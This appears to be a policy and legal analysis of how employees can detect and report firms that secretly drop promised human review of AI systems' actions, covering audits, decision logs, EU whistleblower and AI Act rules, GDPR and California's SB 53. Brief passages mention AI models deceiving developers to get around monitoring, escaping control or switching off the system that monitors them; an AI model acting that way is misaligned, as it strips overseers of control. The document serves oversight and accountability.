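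Employees can justify staying silent more easily when the rules are unclear. Almost everyone knows submitting a false invoice is wrong, but few employees know exactly which actions their firm has promised to have a person approve. If the contract requires "appropriate human oversight", a reviewer can't easily tell whether skipping low-risk cases breaks it. To report it, she would have to accuse her employer of breaking a promise she might have misread.

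People may also assume that someone else will speak up. In the running example, forty people could know about the skipped reviews, and each may think that compliance staff have already noticed or that a more senior colleague should raise the problem. Each person may feel less responsible as more people know, so forty witnesses don't make a report forty times as likely as one witness would.

Besides keeping quiet or going to the authorities, an employee might talk to the colleague responsible, ask her manager or call a hotline. In *From Inaction to External Whistleblowing*, Kaptein examines how an organisation's ethical culture affects which response people choose. A firm that punishes reviewers for slowing things down probably discourages even the mildest ways of speaking up.

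### Do internal reporting channels work?

Many people first tell someone they already know. Among ACFE's whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel, 32% went to their direct supervisor, more than twice the share that went to any other recipient. Telling a supervisor is sensible when a colleague is stealing, but it can fail badly if the supervisor asked for the exemption rule.

Companies set up hotlines, which may be phone lines, web forms or email addresses, partly so that employees can report problems without going through their supervisor. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested whether hotlines work by sending four invented inquiries to nearly 250 large US companies. Two concerned possible bribery and financial manipulation, and the other two concerned harassment and discrimination. He chose the companies at random from two stock market indexes of large and medium-sized firms,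 sent the inquiries in random order over two months, and checked for a reply after about two weeks. An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), describes the test in more detail.

A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a broken web link or an email address that rejected messages. One supposedly anonymous hotline accepted messages only from employees' company email accounts. At another, the person who answered said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report. Soltes also found that 13% of the companies explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, and companies with more recent legal violations were more likely to do so.

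More than 90% of the companies replied in time once an inquiry got through. This is encouraging because critics often say companies set up hotlines for show and ignore the inquiries they receive.

Companies gave very different answers to the same inquiries. One inquiry was about whether a company should let a city council member use its car park for his child's school, although he might later influence planning decisions that affected the company. Most companies wanted more information, and the 46 that gave a definite answer split about evenly between yes and no. In another inquiry, some companies treated a request to hold back invoices as possible fraud, while others called it ordinary cash management. Compliance officers would probably disagree at least as much about a rule that lets low-risk cases skip review after 6 p.m.

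A reply doesn't mean that anyone will investigate. Soltes asked for guidance, supplied no further details and made no accusations, so he couldn't see what companies did with a serious complaint. But he cites the bank Wells Fargo, where staff repeatedly used the hotline to report colleagues who were creating fraudulent customer accounts, and officers didn't follow up. He also cites the security company ADT, where staff called the hotline more than seven times over two years about one theft scheme before anyone investigated properly. An ADT audit manager estimated that the scheme cost the company more than $100,000, and that acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

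Who receives the reports also matters. *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, from the Institute of Internal Auditors, found that 41% of organisations run their hotline entirely in-house and only 11% leave it entirely to an outside company. If senior managers approved the skipped reviews, an in-house hotline may deliver the complaint to people who work for them. An outside operator may not solve this, because it usually passes the complaint back to the company. The Journal of Accountancy also describes research in which the way companies set up their reporting programmes sometimes made employees less willing to report fraud.

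The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published a study of internal reporting systems in 2020. Companies whose staff used these systems more actively faced fewer serious lawsuits and paid smaller settlements, according to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*. A summary of the research by NAVEX, which sells hotlines, adds that these companies were also more profitable (*Strength in Numbers*). Reporting may not have caused these differences, since companies that treat staff well may both receive more reports and break fewer rules.

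Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about judging a firm by its number of complaints. A firm whose engineers report 30 doubtful approvals a year may have better oversight than a competitor whose engineers report none. If rivals or regulators treated every report as a sign of guilt, managers would have a reason to discourage reporting.

### From missing money to missing reviews

Fraud usually leaves a victim, a missing sum or a false figure in the accounts. A skipped human review may leave none of these, so comparing the firm's books with its bank statements may not reveal it. The nearest equivalent check is to match completed actions with human approvals. This could expose a rule that exempts some actions from review, but not reviews that are done in name only, because every action would still have an approval.

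The firm's customers and suppliers would also help less. They sent almost a third of the tips in ACFE's data, perhaps often because they noticed a wrong bill or a strange request. Short sellers and analysts together exposed 29% of the corporate frauds that did not come out through the company's own governance, but they look for weak finances and would have little reason to investigate a firm that had cut its costs and was still serving its customers well.

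A partial defection can also look like good management. Colleagues can usually see that an employee who steals is serving himself, but an engineer who removes 50 slow reviews a week seems to be helping customers and saving money, and her manager may praise her for it.

A firm might make the change in small steps, exempting five routine actions a week in January, ten in March and twenty in June. Each decision would seem only slightly bolder than the last, and new employees would take the current number as normal. By the time it reached 50, perhaps nobody would remember deciding to break the promise.

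Other differences make a partial defection easier to detect than a theft. A dishonest accountant may work alone and hide her fraud from everyone, but a firm that partially defects usually needs engineers to change the software and managers to plan the work, so more people are likely to see part of it. Software also tends to leave traces, such as the date of a rule change. An employee who becomes suspicious may be able to find strong evidence quickly.

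Insiders probably know about skipped reviews more often than about a typical fraud, but they recognise them as misconduct and report them less often. Outsiders will also notice them less often. The 33% detection rate is therefore more likely too high than too low for this kind of misconduct, at least while no visible harm occurs. A serious accident could change this quickly, because investigators would ask who had approved the action.

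### Matching the method to the defection

The table compares insiders, decision logs and audits as ways to detect the four forms of partial defection. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements. They assume that the firm keeps its own logs and that auditors can examine records and speak to staff.

| Form of partial defection | Insiders | Decision logs | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
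| A rule exempts some actions from review | **Moderate.** Engineers can read the rule, but may not know that it breaks a promise | **Strong** with an independent count of actions; **weak** if the log leaves out exempt cases | **Strong** if auditors start from completed actions; **weak** if they start from approvals |
| Nominal review | **Moderate.** Reviewers know what they skipped, but may blame themselves or fear blame | **Weak** alone; **moderate** if the log also records how long each review took | **Moderate.** Auditors can plant faulty cases and interview reviewers |
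| A second process outside the declared one | **Moderate to weak.** Few people may know, but they may be the only ones who do | **Very weak.** The declared log doesn't cover the process | **Weak** unless auditors can also check computing bills, network traffic or payments |
| Too few reviewers | **Moderate.** The whole team sees the problem, but may regard it as a normal staffing shortage | **Moderate.** Long queues and very short reviews are warning signs | **Strong.** Auditors can compare cases, working hours and the time a proper review takes |

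Insiders aren't rated "strong" in any row, because knowing about a practice is only the first step towards a useful report. But they are more valuable than their ratings suggest, because their weaknesses differ from those of records. For example, a firm that prevents a log entry from being created still can't easily make an engineer forget that she wrote the exemption rule.

An audit can be very effective at detecting a rule that exempts some actions from review. If 5% of actions skip review, a random sample of 60 completed actions will include at least one that skipped it about 95% of the time. This works only if the list of actions is complete and the auditor spots the missing approval.

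If an engineer tells an auditor that the auditor's list of payments stops at 6 p.m., the auditor can ask the bank for the overnight payments, which can make a weak audit strong. The engineer wouldn't need to prove that the firm had broken its contract or hand over confidential files. This kind of cooperation tends not to show up in fraud statistics, because researchers usually credit each discovery to whatever first revealed it. They would count this case as a tip, although the bank's records would supply most of the proof.

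Tips are hardest to replace when the firm runs an undeclared process, because someone who works on it could report it even though no check of the declared system would reveal it.

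## When does EU law protect someone who reports it?

An engineer who reports that 50 actions a week skip human review could lose her job for it. EU law protects her if she has reasonable grounds to believe that her employer is breaking certain EU rules. Since 2 August 2026, those rules have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. But the Act's duties on human oversight don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now she may have to rely on an older law, such as the one on data protection.

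### Whom the law protects, and for what

The AI Act leaves the details of whistleblower protection to the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which Article 87 applies to reports of infringements of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). That directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law.

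The directive's *personal scope*, meaning the people it protects, is wide. It includes employees, civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, trainees and anyone who works for a contractor or supplier. It also includes former employees and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. The directive also protects colleagues who help with a report and relatives who could suffer at work because of it. All forty people in the running example would qualify, including the contractors.

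A reviewer who has approved hundreds of cases without reading them is in a weaker position than other insiders who report. The directive protects her from punishment for reporting, but it doesn't excuse the earlier approvals, so her employer could still try to discipline her for them.

To qualify for protection, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the directive covers. She doesn't have to prove the breach, and she stays protected if she made an honest and reasonable mistake. Her motives don't affect whether she qualifies. Someone who knowingly reports false information can face penalties.

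Under the directive, a protected report can concern a plainly unlawful act or one that defeats "the object or the purpose" of a rule. The second category could help an insider who reports that human review is only nominal, because her employer can produce a human approval for every case and claim that it followed the rule's wording.

### Where to report

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, and financial firms covered by the EU laws listed in the directive need one whatever their size. An impartial person or department must follow up on reports, but the firm chooses who counts as impartial, so the channel can have the same weakness as any in-house hotline. The firm has seven days to acknowledge a report and then three months to tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do.

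She can also report to a public authority without telling her employer first. The authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. At 50 skipped reviews a week, the firm would let through about 650 more actions in three months and 1,300 in six. National law may also allow the authority to close a case as "clearly minor", and a firm that properly reviews 95% of its cases would probably ask it to do so. The engineer would still be protected if the authority closed the case.

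The conditions for public disclosure are much narrower. She can go to the press if she has already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. Otherwise she needs reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- The breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- Reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation.
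- An authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is involved.

Fifty payments that have so far harmed nobody probably don't amount to an imminent danger. Her best argument might be that the firm keeps its own decision log and could alter it before an inspector arrives, but relying on that alone would be risky.

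The directive's protected channels do not include private messages to a competitor, so an engineer who told a competitor about the skipped reviews would probably have no protection, even if that competitor had made the same promise and wanted to know whether others were keeping it.

### Protection against retaliation

The directive prohibits retaliation by dismissal, demotion, bad references, blacklisting, intimidation and many other means, as well as threats of retaliation. It also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds.

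If the firm dismissed a reviewer two months after her report and said that she worked too slowly, it would have to justify the decision. It might have figures to support its claim, because a reviewer who reads every file will probably be slower than colleagues who don't.

The whistleblower isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to believe this was necessary to reveal the breach. Her employer can't make her sign these rights away in an employment contract. The protection covers only what is necessary for the report, so a copy of the exemption rule and a list of skipped actions would be easier to defend than a copy of all the company's code. She could be prosecuted if she committed a crime to get the information, such as breaking into a colleague's account.

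### Gaps in national law

A directive tells governments what their laws must achieve, so an employee usually relies on the whistleblower law of her own country. Koivula and Koch write in a guide for potential whistleblowers that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025. They also cite a 2024 report in which the European Commission found that several countries needed to improve their laws, including the subjects covered and the protection against retaliation. The option of going public also differs from country to country.

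Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the national laws of some of the 27 EU countries may not yet mention the AI Act. Koivula and Koch expected some countries to update their laws late, and when they wrote their guide, Ireland had not named an authority to receive disclosures about AI. A court might read an outdated national law as covering the Act anyway, since EU regulations apply without national legislation, but few employees will want to rely on that argument before a court has accepted it.

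National security is a larger gap in protection. The directive leaves it to the member states and does not override their rules on classified information. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a member state's army ran a targeting system like Lavender and its officers approved each target in 20 seconds, Article 87 would not protect an officer who reported it.

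### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, opened its own channel for insiders on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The inbox is especially useful for a partial defection, because the first report may describe only a few missing approvals and investigators will want to know where to find the rest.

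The AI Office aims to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to tell the whistleblower within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, a non-profit that Koch founded to support insiders at AI companies, gave limited advice on the tool's policies. It welcomes the policies but says it can't verify how well they work in practice.

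The Commission's page gives no figures on how many people have used the tool, so outsiders can't judge whether AI company staff trust it. Member states that hold central figures on reports to their own authorities must send them to the Commission each year, but the directive doesn't require a separate count of reports about AI.

Many insiders would need to report to an authority other than the AI Office. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, including one that a lender buys from an outside supplier. A loan officer who used the AI Office's tool would probably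 learn within 14 working days that she had to report elsewhere.

The insider could also choose the wrong form. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* explains that people and organisations with no connection to the company can use it, so a rival could file a complaint. The tool doesn't accept complaints about the main duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build products on another developer's model have a separate channel for those, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*.

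### Does the AI Act forbid the removal of human oversight?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

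Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a person to approve every decision. A firm could comply by having trained staff monitor the system and interrupt it when necessary, which Baum and Laux compare to a switch rather than a gate. So a firm that secretly exempts 50 actions from approval could break its own promise without breaching Article 14. It would be more likely to breach Article 26 if the provider's instructions called for individual approval. Understaffing might be easier to challenge, because reviewers who have less than five minutes for a 12-minute job can hardly have the support they need.

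"High-risk" also has a narrower meaning in the Act than in everyday speech. It covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among those uses. Large payments and software changes are not on the list, though they can do serious damage.

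Even for listed uses, the duties have not started. The AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the 16 months before December 2027, the law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but the Act's main rules on human oversight do not yet apply. The directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", so a report in November 2027 that a lender had no reviewers and no plan to hire any might qualify. The same report in October 2026 would be much weaker, because the lender would still have 14 months to prepare.

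### What a lender's employee could report

Suppose the firm in the running example is a lender whose AI system decides 1,000 consumer loan applications a week. The lender tells applicants that a loan officer confirms each decision, but 50 of the 1,000 go out without that confirmation. An employee who discovers this in October 2026 doesn't have to wait for the AI Act, because the whistleblower directive already covers data protection and consumer law.

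Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The lender may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under this article if a lender draws strongly on the score.

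The 50 unreviewed decisions would probably fall under Article 22. The lender could argue that automation was necessary for the contract, but this would be hard to defend when its staff reviewed the other 950 applications by hand. It would also have to explain why it told applicants that a loan officer had confirmed the decision, since the GDPR requires firms to tell people about such automated decisions.

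Nominal human review might not protect the lender either. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities rejected the literal reading of Article 22, under which any human involvement is enough. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A loan officer who clicks "approve" without opening the file would not meet that standard.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a firm could use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. This would weaken the argument based on the other 950 applications. The proposal is in a separate bill from the AI Omnibus, which did not change the GDPR.

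The lender's promise of human review could itself be a breach. The whistleblower directive also covers the EU law on unfair commercial practices, which forbids false statements likely to affect a consumer's decision to buy. Some applicants may choose this lender because it promises that a person will look at their case. Protection on this ground doesn't depend on a legal duty to have human review, so it may suit a partial defection best. The American lawsuit similarly relied on UnitedHealth's written statements about who would decide claims. But if the lender's customers are companies, neither this law nor Article 22 is likely to help.

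Consumer credit law will add another route from 20 November 2026, when new EU rules give borrowers the right to ask for human intervention if a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay. If a lender promised such a review but had someone approve the automated result without checking it, its staff would have something more definite to report.

By 2028 the lender's employee may also be able to rely on Article 26, depending on the age of the system. Under the AI Omnibus, a high-risk system can be exempt from the new duties if the same type and model was already lawfully on the EU market before they began and its design has not changed significantly. A system that the lender first used in 2026 could therefore still be exempt in 2028. The employee might argue that a rule exempting 50 applications from review is a significant change of design, and the lender would probably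 answer that it had changed only its own working methods. She is unlikely to know when the supplier sold the first copy, but the reasonable grounds test protects her if she makes a sensible mistake about whether the Act applies.

### What a frontier developer's employee could report

Now suppose the firm is a *frontier developer*, one of the companies that train the AI models needing the most computing power. Its AI agents make 1,000 high-risk changes a week to its own software, and the firm has publicly promised that an engineer approves each one. These changes aren't decisions about loan applicants or other consumers, so Article 22 and consumer law are of little use.

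The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models are more relevant. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes such a risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier developer. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus did not postpone these duties, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

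None of these duties requires a person to approve each action. Whether secretly dropping human approval breaches EU law therefore depends largely on what the company has told the AI Office. If the company described human approval as one of its safeguards against a model escaping control, secretly dropping it could mean the company was no longer reducing that risk as the Act requires. The company could also be fined for giving a false answer to a formal request for information. If it promised human approval only in a blog post or in a contract with an American customer, there might be no breach of EU law to report.

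Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of AI. Yet a developer may be most tempted to remove human approval of agents' actions in internal use, because its own engineers have to wait for that approval.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show how they meet the Act's requirements, partly addresses staff reports. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and by not retaliating against staff who give authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. An engineer could cite these terms in a dispute, but they are weaker than a right she can enforce in court. The AI Omnibus describes such codes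 as having "limited legal effect", and Meta declined to sign this one.

Many of the engineers who know most about frontier models work in the United States. They can use the AI Office's tool, but AIWI warns that EU law would not protect someone in California from retaliation. They would have to rely on the tool's confidentiality and on American law, including California's rules for frontier developers.

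Rivals may hear no more about a report to the AI Office than about an internal one. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the office prefers to start with discussions with the developer, called "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers if these fail.

The December 2027 rules may change little for this developer. If it sells a system for a listed use, such as screening job applicants, it will have to design that system for effective human oversight. But the rules will not require an engineer to approve the changes that AI agents make to the company's own software, so a whistleblower's strongest evidence may still be a document in which the company told the AI Office that someone would approve those changes.

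## When do California and US federal law protect someone who reports it?

In California, protection depends mainly on whether the company publicly promised the human review. Since January 2026, state law has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so any employee who reports that her company secretly stopped following its framework is reporting a breach of the law. If the company never promised the review, most of its staff have no such protection. Federal law adds little, because the main whistleblower bill for the AI industry was still pending in November 2026.

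### A general law and a special one for AI

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. An employer may not punish an employee for disclosing information that she has reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. She can tell a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, according to the full text reprinted by the law firm Shouse Law Group. Her employer also may not punish her for refusing to take part in a violation. A reviewer could therefore refuse to approve files she hasn't opened, if approving them would break the law.

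Section 1102.5 doesn't protect warnings about conduct that is dangerous but legal. For example, a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create a clear risk without breaking any law. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, takes this example from a working group that advised the governor.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made that kind of broken promise unlawful for the biggest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Its rules for frontier developers are stricter for "large" ones, meaning companies with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*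 (2025). The framework has to cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, whereas EU law is less clear about internal use.

SB 53 also forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

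Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties. SB 53, in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, also protects "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

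Few companies are in this group. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI was the only large one, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The number has probably grown since, as companies train larger models. A bank that only uses another company's model is not a frontier developer, however risky that use is.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

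Under section 1107, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a very large harm in a single incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to property. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
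- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. A risk of hundreds of deaths at different times and through different routes might not qualify either, because the deaths might not come from a single incident.

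Removing human review can therefore help make a dangerous act a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, but the harm still has to be enormous. If an AI system made 50 unreviewed payments in a week and all were thefts, they would have to average more than $20 million each to exceed $1 billion. A court would also have to treat all 50 as one incident.

It's unclear who is a covered employee. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because unauthorised access to a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. In the running example, the broad reading could cover thirty of the forty people and the narrow reading only three.

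### If the company promised the review

Suppose a large frontier developer's framework promises that an engineer will approve each of the 1,000 high-risk changes its AI agents make to its software every week, but the company secretly exempts 50 of them. The company has failed to comply with its framework, and any claim that it does comply may also be unlawful. Every employee among the forty can report this, including the engineer who wrote the exemption rule and a reviewer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents. An employee who reports it needs reasonable cause to believe there is a violation, and the published promise and the exemption rule should provide much of that cause.

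The law forbids only *materially* false statements, so the company might argue that its public statements were legal because it reviewed 95% of the changes. But the duty to comply with the framework has no exception for immaterial violations. Executives might also claim that they didn't know about the exemption, but that would be much harder to claim once an employee had told them.

SB 53 doesn't set a standard for how much human review a company must promise, so it may encourage companies to make promises too vague for an engineer to show that they were broken.

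A company can also rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A firm that began skipping reviews on the day it rewrote its framework could let through about 214 actions before it had to publish the change, and until then outsiders would still see the old promise. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from the published version. If the promise of human approval is in a redacted passage, some employees may be able to read it, but rivals can't.

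The promise doesn't have to be in the framework. A blog post claiming that engineers approve every change so that a model can't escape control is a statement about managing catastrophic risk. Any frontier developer that publishes such a claim breaks the law if it is materially false, unless the good-faith exception applies. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers, but section 1102.5 protects their employees who report the violation. A promise that staff review customers' large payments is probably not a statement about catastrophic risk, because those reviews are meant to catch ordinary mistakes and fraud.

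If the firm in the example is a bank or an insurer that has never trained a frontier model, its employees need to find another law that skipping the reviews breaks. Since 2025, for instance, California has required that a doctor or other qualified health professional make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Employees could argue that a doctor who signs the software's refusals without reading them has not made those decisions.

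### If the company never promised it

Suppose instead that the same developer's framework mentions only automated monitoring, but its engineers have always approved high-risk changes. If a manager ends that practice for 50 changes a week, it is not a partial defection, because the company had no oversight commitment to break. Rivals might still worry about it just as much.

Section 1102.5 probably doesn't protect an engineer who reports this change to the state. A covered employee could report it with protection if she had reasonable cause to believe that it created a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, for example because the unreviewed changes could let a model switch off the system that monitors it. If she feared only a week-long outage for customers, she probably wouldn't be protected either.

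| What the developer did | Any employee in California | Covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly skipped reviews that its framework promises | Protected | Protected |
| Made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk | Protected | Protected |
| Dropped a review it never promised, creating a catastrophic risk | Usually not protected | Protected |
| Dropped a review it never promised, creating a smaller risk | Usually not protected | Usually not protected |

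"Usually" allows for cases in which dropping the review breaks some other law.

### Where a report can go

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, the company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

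This channel should be better than an ordinary hotline that delivers the complaint to whoever ordered the exemption, because the board should hear of the complaint within about three months. But the company still designs the channel. LawAI warns that the company could put in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, in charge of it, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If only twelve people can use the channel and two of them know about the exemption rule, the company may identify her quickly.

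A covered employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company learns her name and punishes her.

Employees can instead go straight to California's Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that officials must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review, but LawAI criticises the external channels for lacking any confidentiality requirement. A covered employee can also tell "a federal authority", although it's unclear whether this includes members of Congress.

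Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 expressly protects someone who goes to the press, even in an emergency, and neither covers a private message to a rival. The EU directive, however, protects public disclosure under certain conditions.

Another large gap is that SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, including outside testers and auditors. Legislators removed them from its protections shortly before it passed. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is an employee. Section 1102.5 also treats some companies as employers of workers they obtain through a labour contractor, so a reviewer from a staffing agency may have a better claim than a self-employed one. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, so the state will depend more on insiders to learn whether a developer follows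 its framework.

An employee also has to be careful about what she hands over. Section 1102.5 doesn't stop an employer from acting against someone who reveals trade secrets, and a company might claim that its exemption rule is a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That should cover sending the rule to the Attorney General but not posting it online.

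### What the company risks

A large frontier developer that fails to follow its framework, or makes an unlawful statement about it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so the maximum for a year with 2,600 skipped reviews could be $1 million if they count as one violation or $2.6 billion if each counts separately. A court would be very unlikely to impose a penalty near the higher figure.

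The penalty for retaliation is far smaller, up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and it goes to the employee. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in that much about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company more, because the employee can also seek damages and her legal fees. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the way the company treated her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A covered employee can also ask a court for a quick order against the retaliation, which stays in force while the company appeals.

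Even if the whistleblower keeps her job, her report of a catastrophic risk may lead to no action. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General may share them with other parts of government and must produce a yearly summary that doesn't identify the employees or the companies. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, so in December 2026 there was still no official count of these reports. Rivals will be able to learn from it that insiders have reported problems somewhere in the industry,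 but not at which company.

### Is SB 53 too narrow?

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that SB 53 covers too few people and sets the threshold for harm too high. She expects companies to exploit every qualification in it, which would make lawsuits long and expensive. She also objects that the law doesn't specify remedies such as back pay, and that it allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration.

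Her objections are strongest for reports of catastrophic risk, although a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the risk exists, not proof. They matter less when a company breaks a promise in its framework, because any employee can report that under section 1102.5 without having to predict a disaster.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thought SB 53 went too far. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that existing law already protected people who reported illegal acts, and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They wanted the law to be clear about what it covers. They thought a phrase like "specific and substantial danger" invites dispute, because researchers trying something new often disagree about what is risky. LawAI favours wider protection, but accepts that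 people responsible for safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports.

The argument for a clear line is convincing when the company has made a specific promise, because an engineer can compare the framework with the exemption rule, but it is a weaker reason to limit who may report a danger. The engineer who maintains the rule may know more about the unreviewed changes than anyone on the safety team, yet she isn't a "covered employee" if that term is read narrowly.

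### New York and Illinois

New York has a broader test that applies to every industry. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that this can include significant harm to a single person. An employee must usually try to tell her employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger. An engineer in New York might therefore be protected if she reports that her company removed a review it had never promised, while a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco would not be.

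New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a developer breaks its duties under it, the developer's New York staff will have a violation of law to report as well as any danger.

Illinois also has a law on frontier AI safety. Since January 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety, so staff there may not need to show that the company broke a promise.

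### The federal proposals

Federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies only when they report on particular subjects, such as fraud against investors, which the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts cover.

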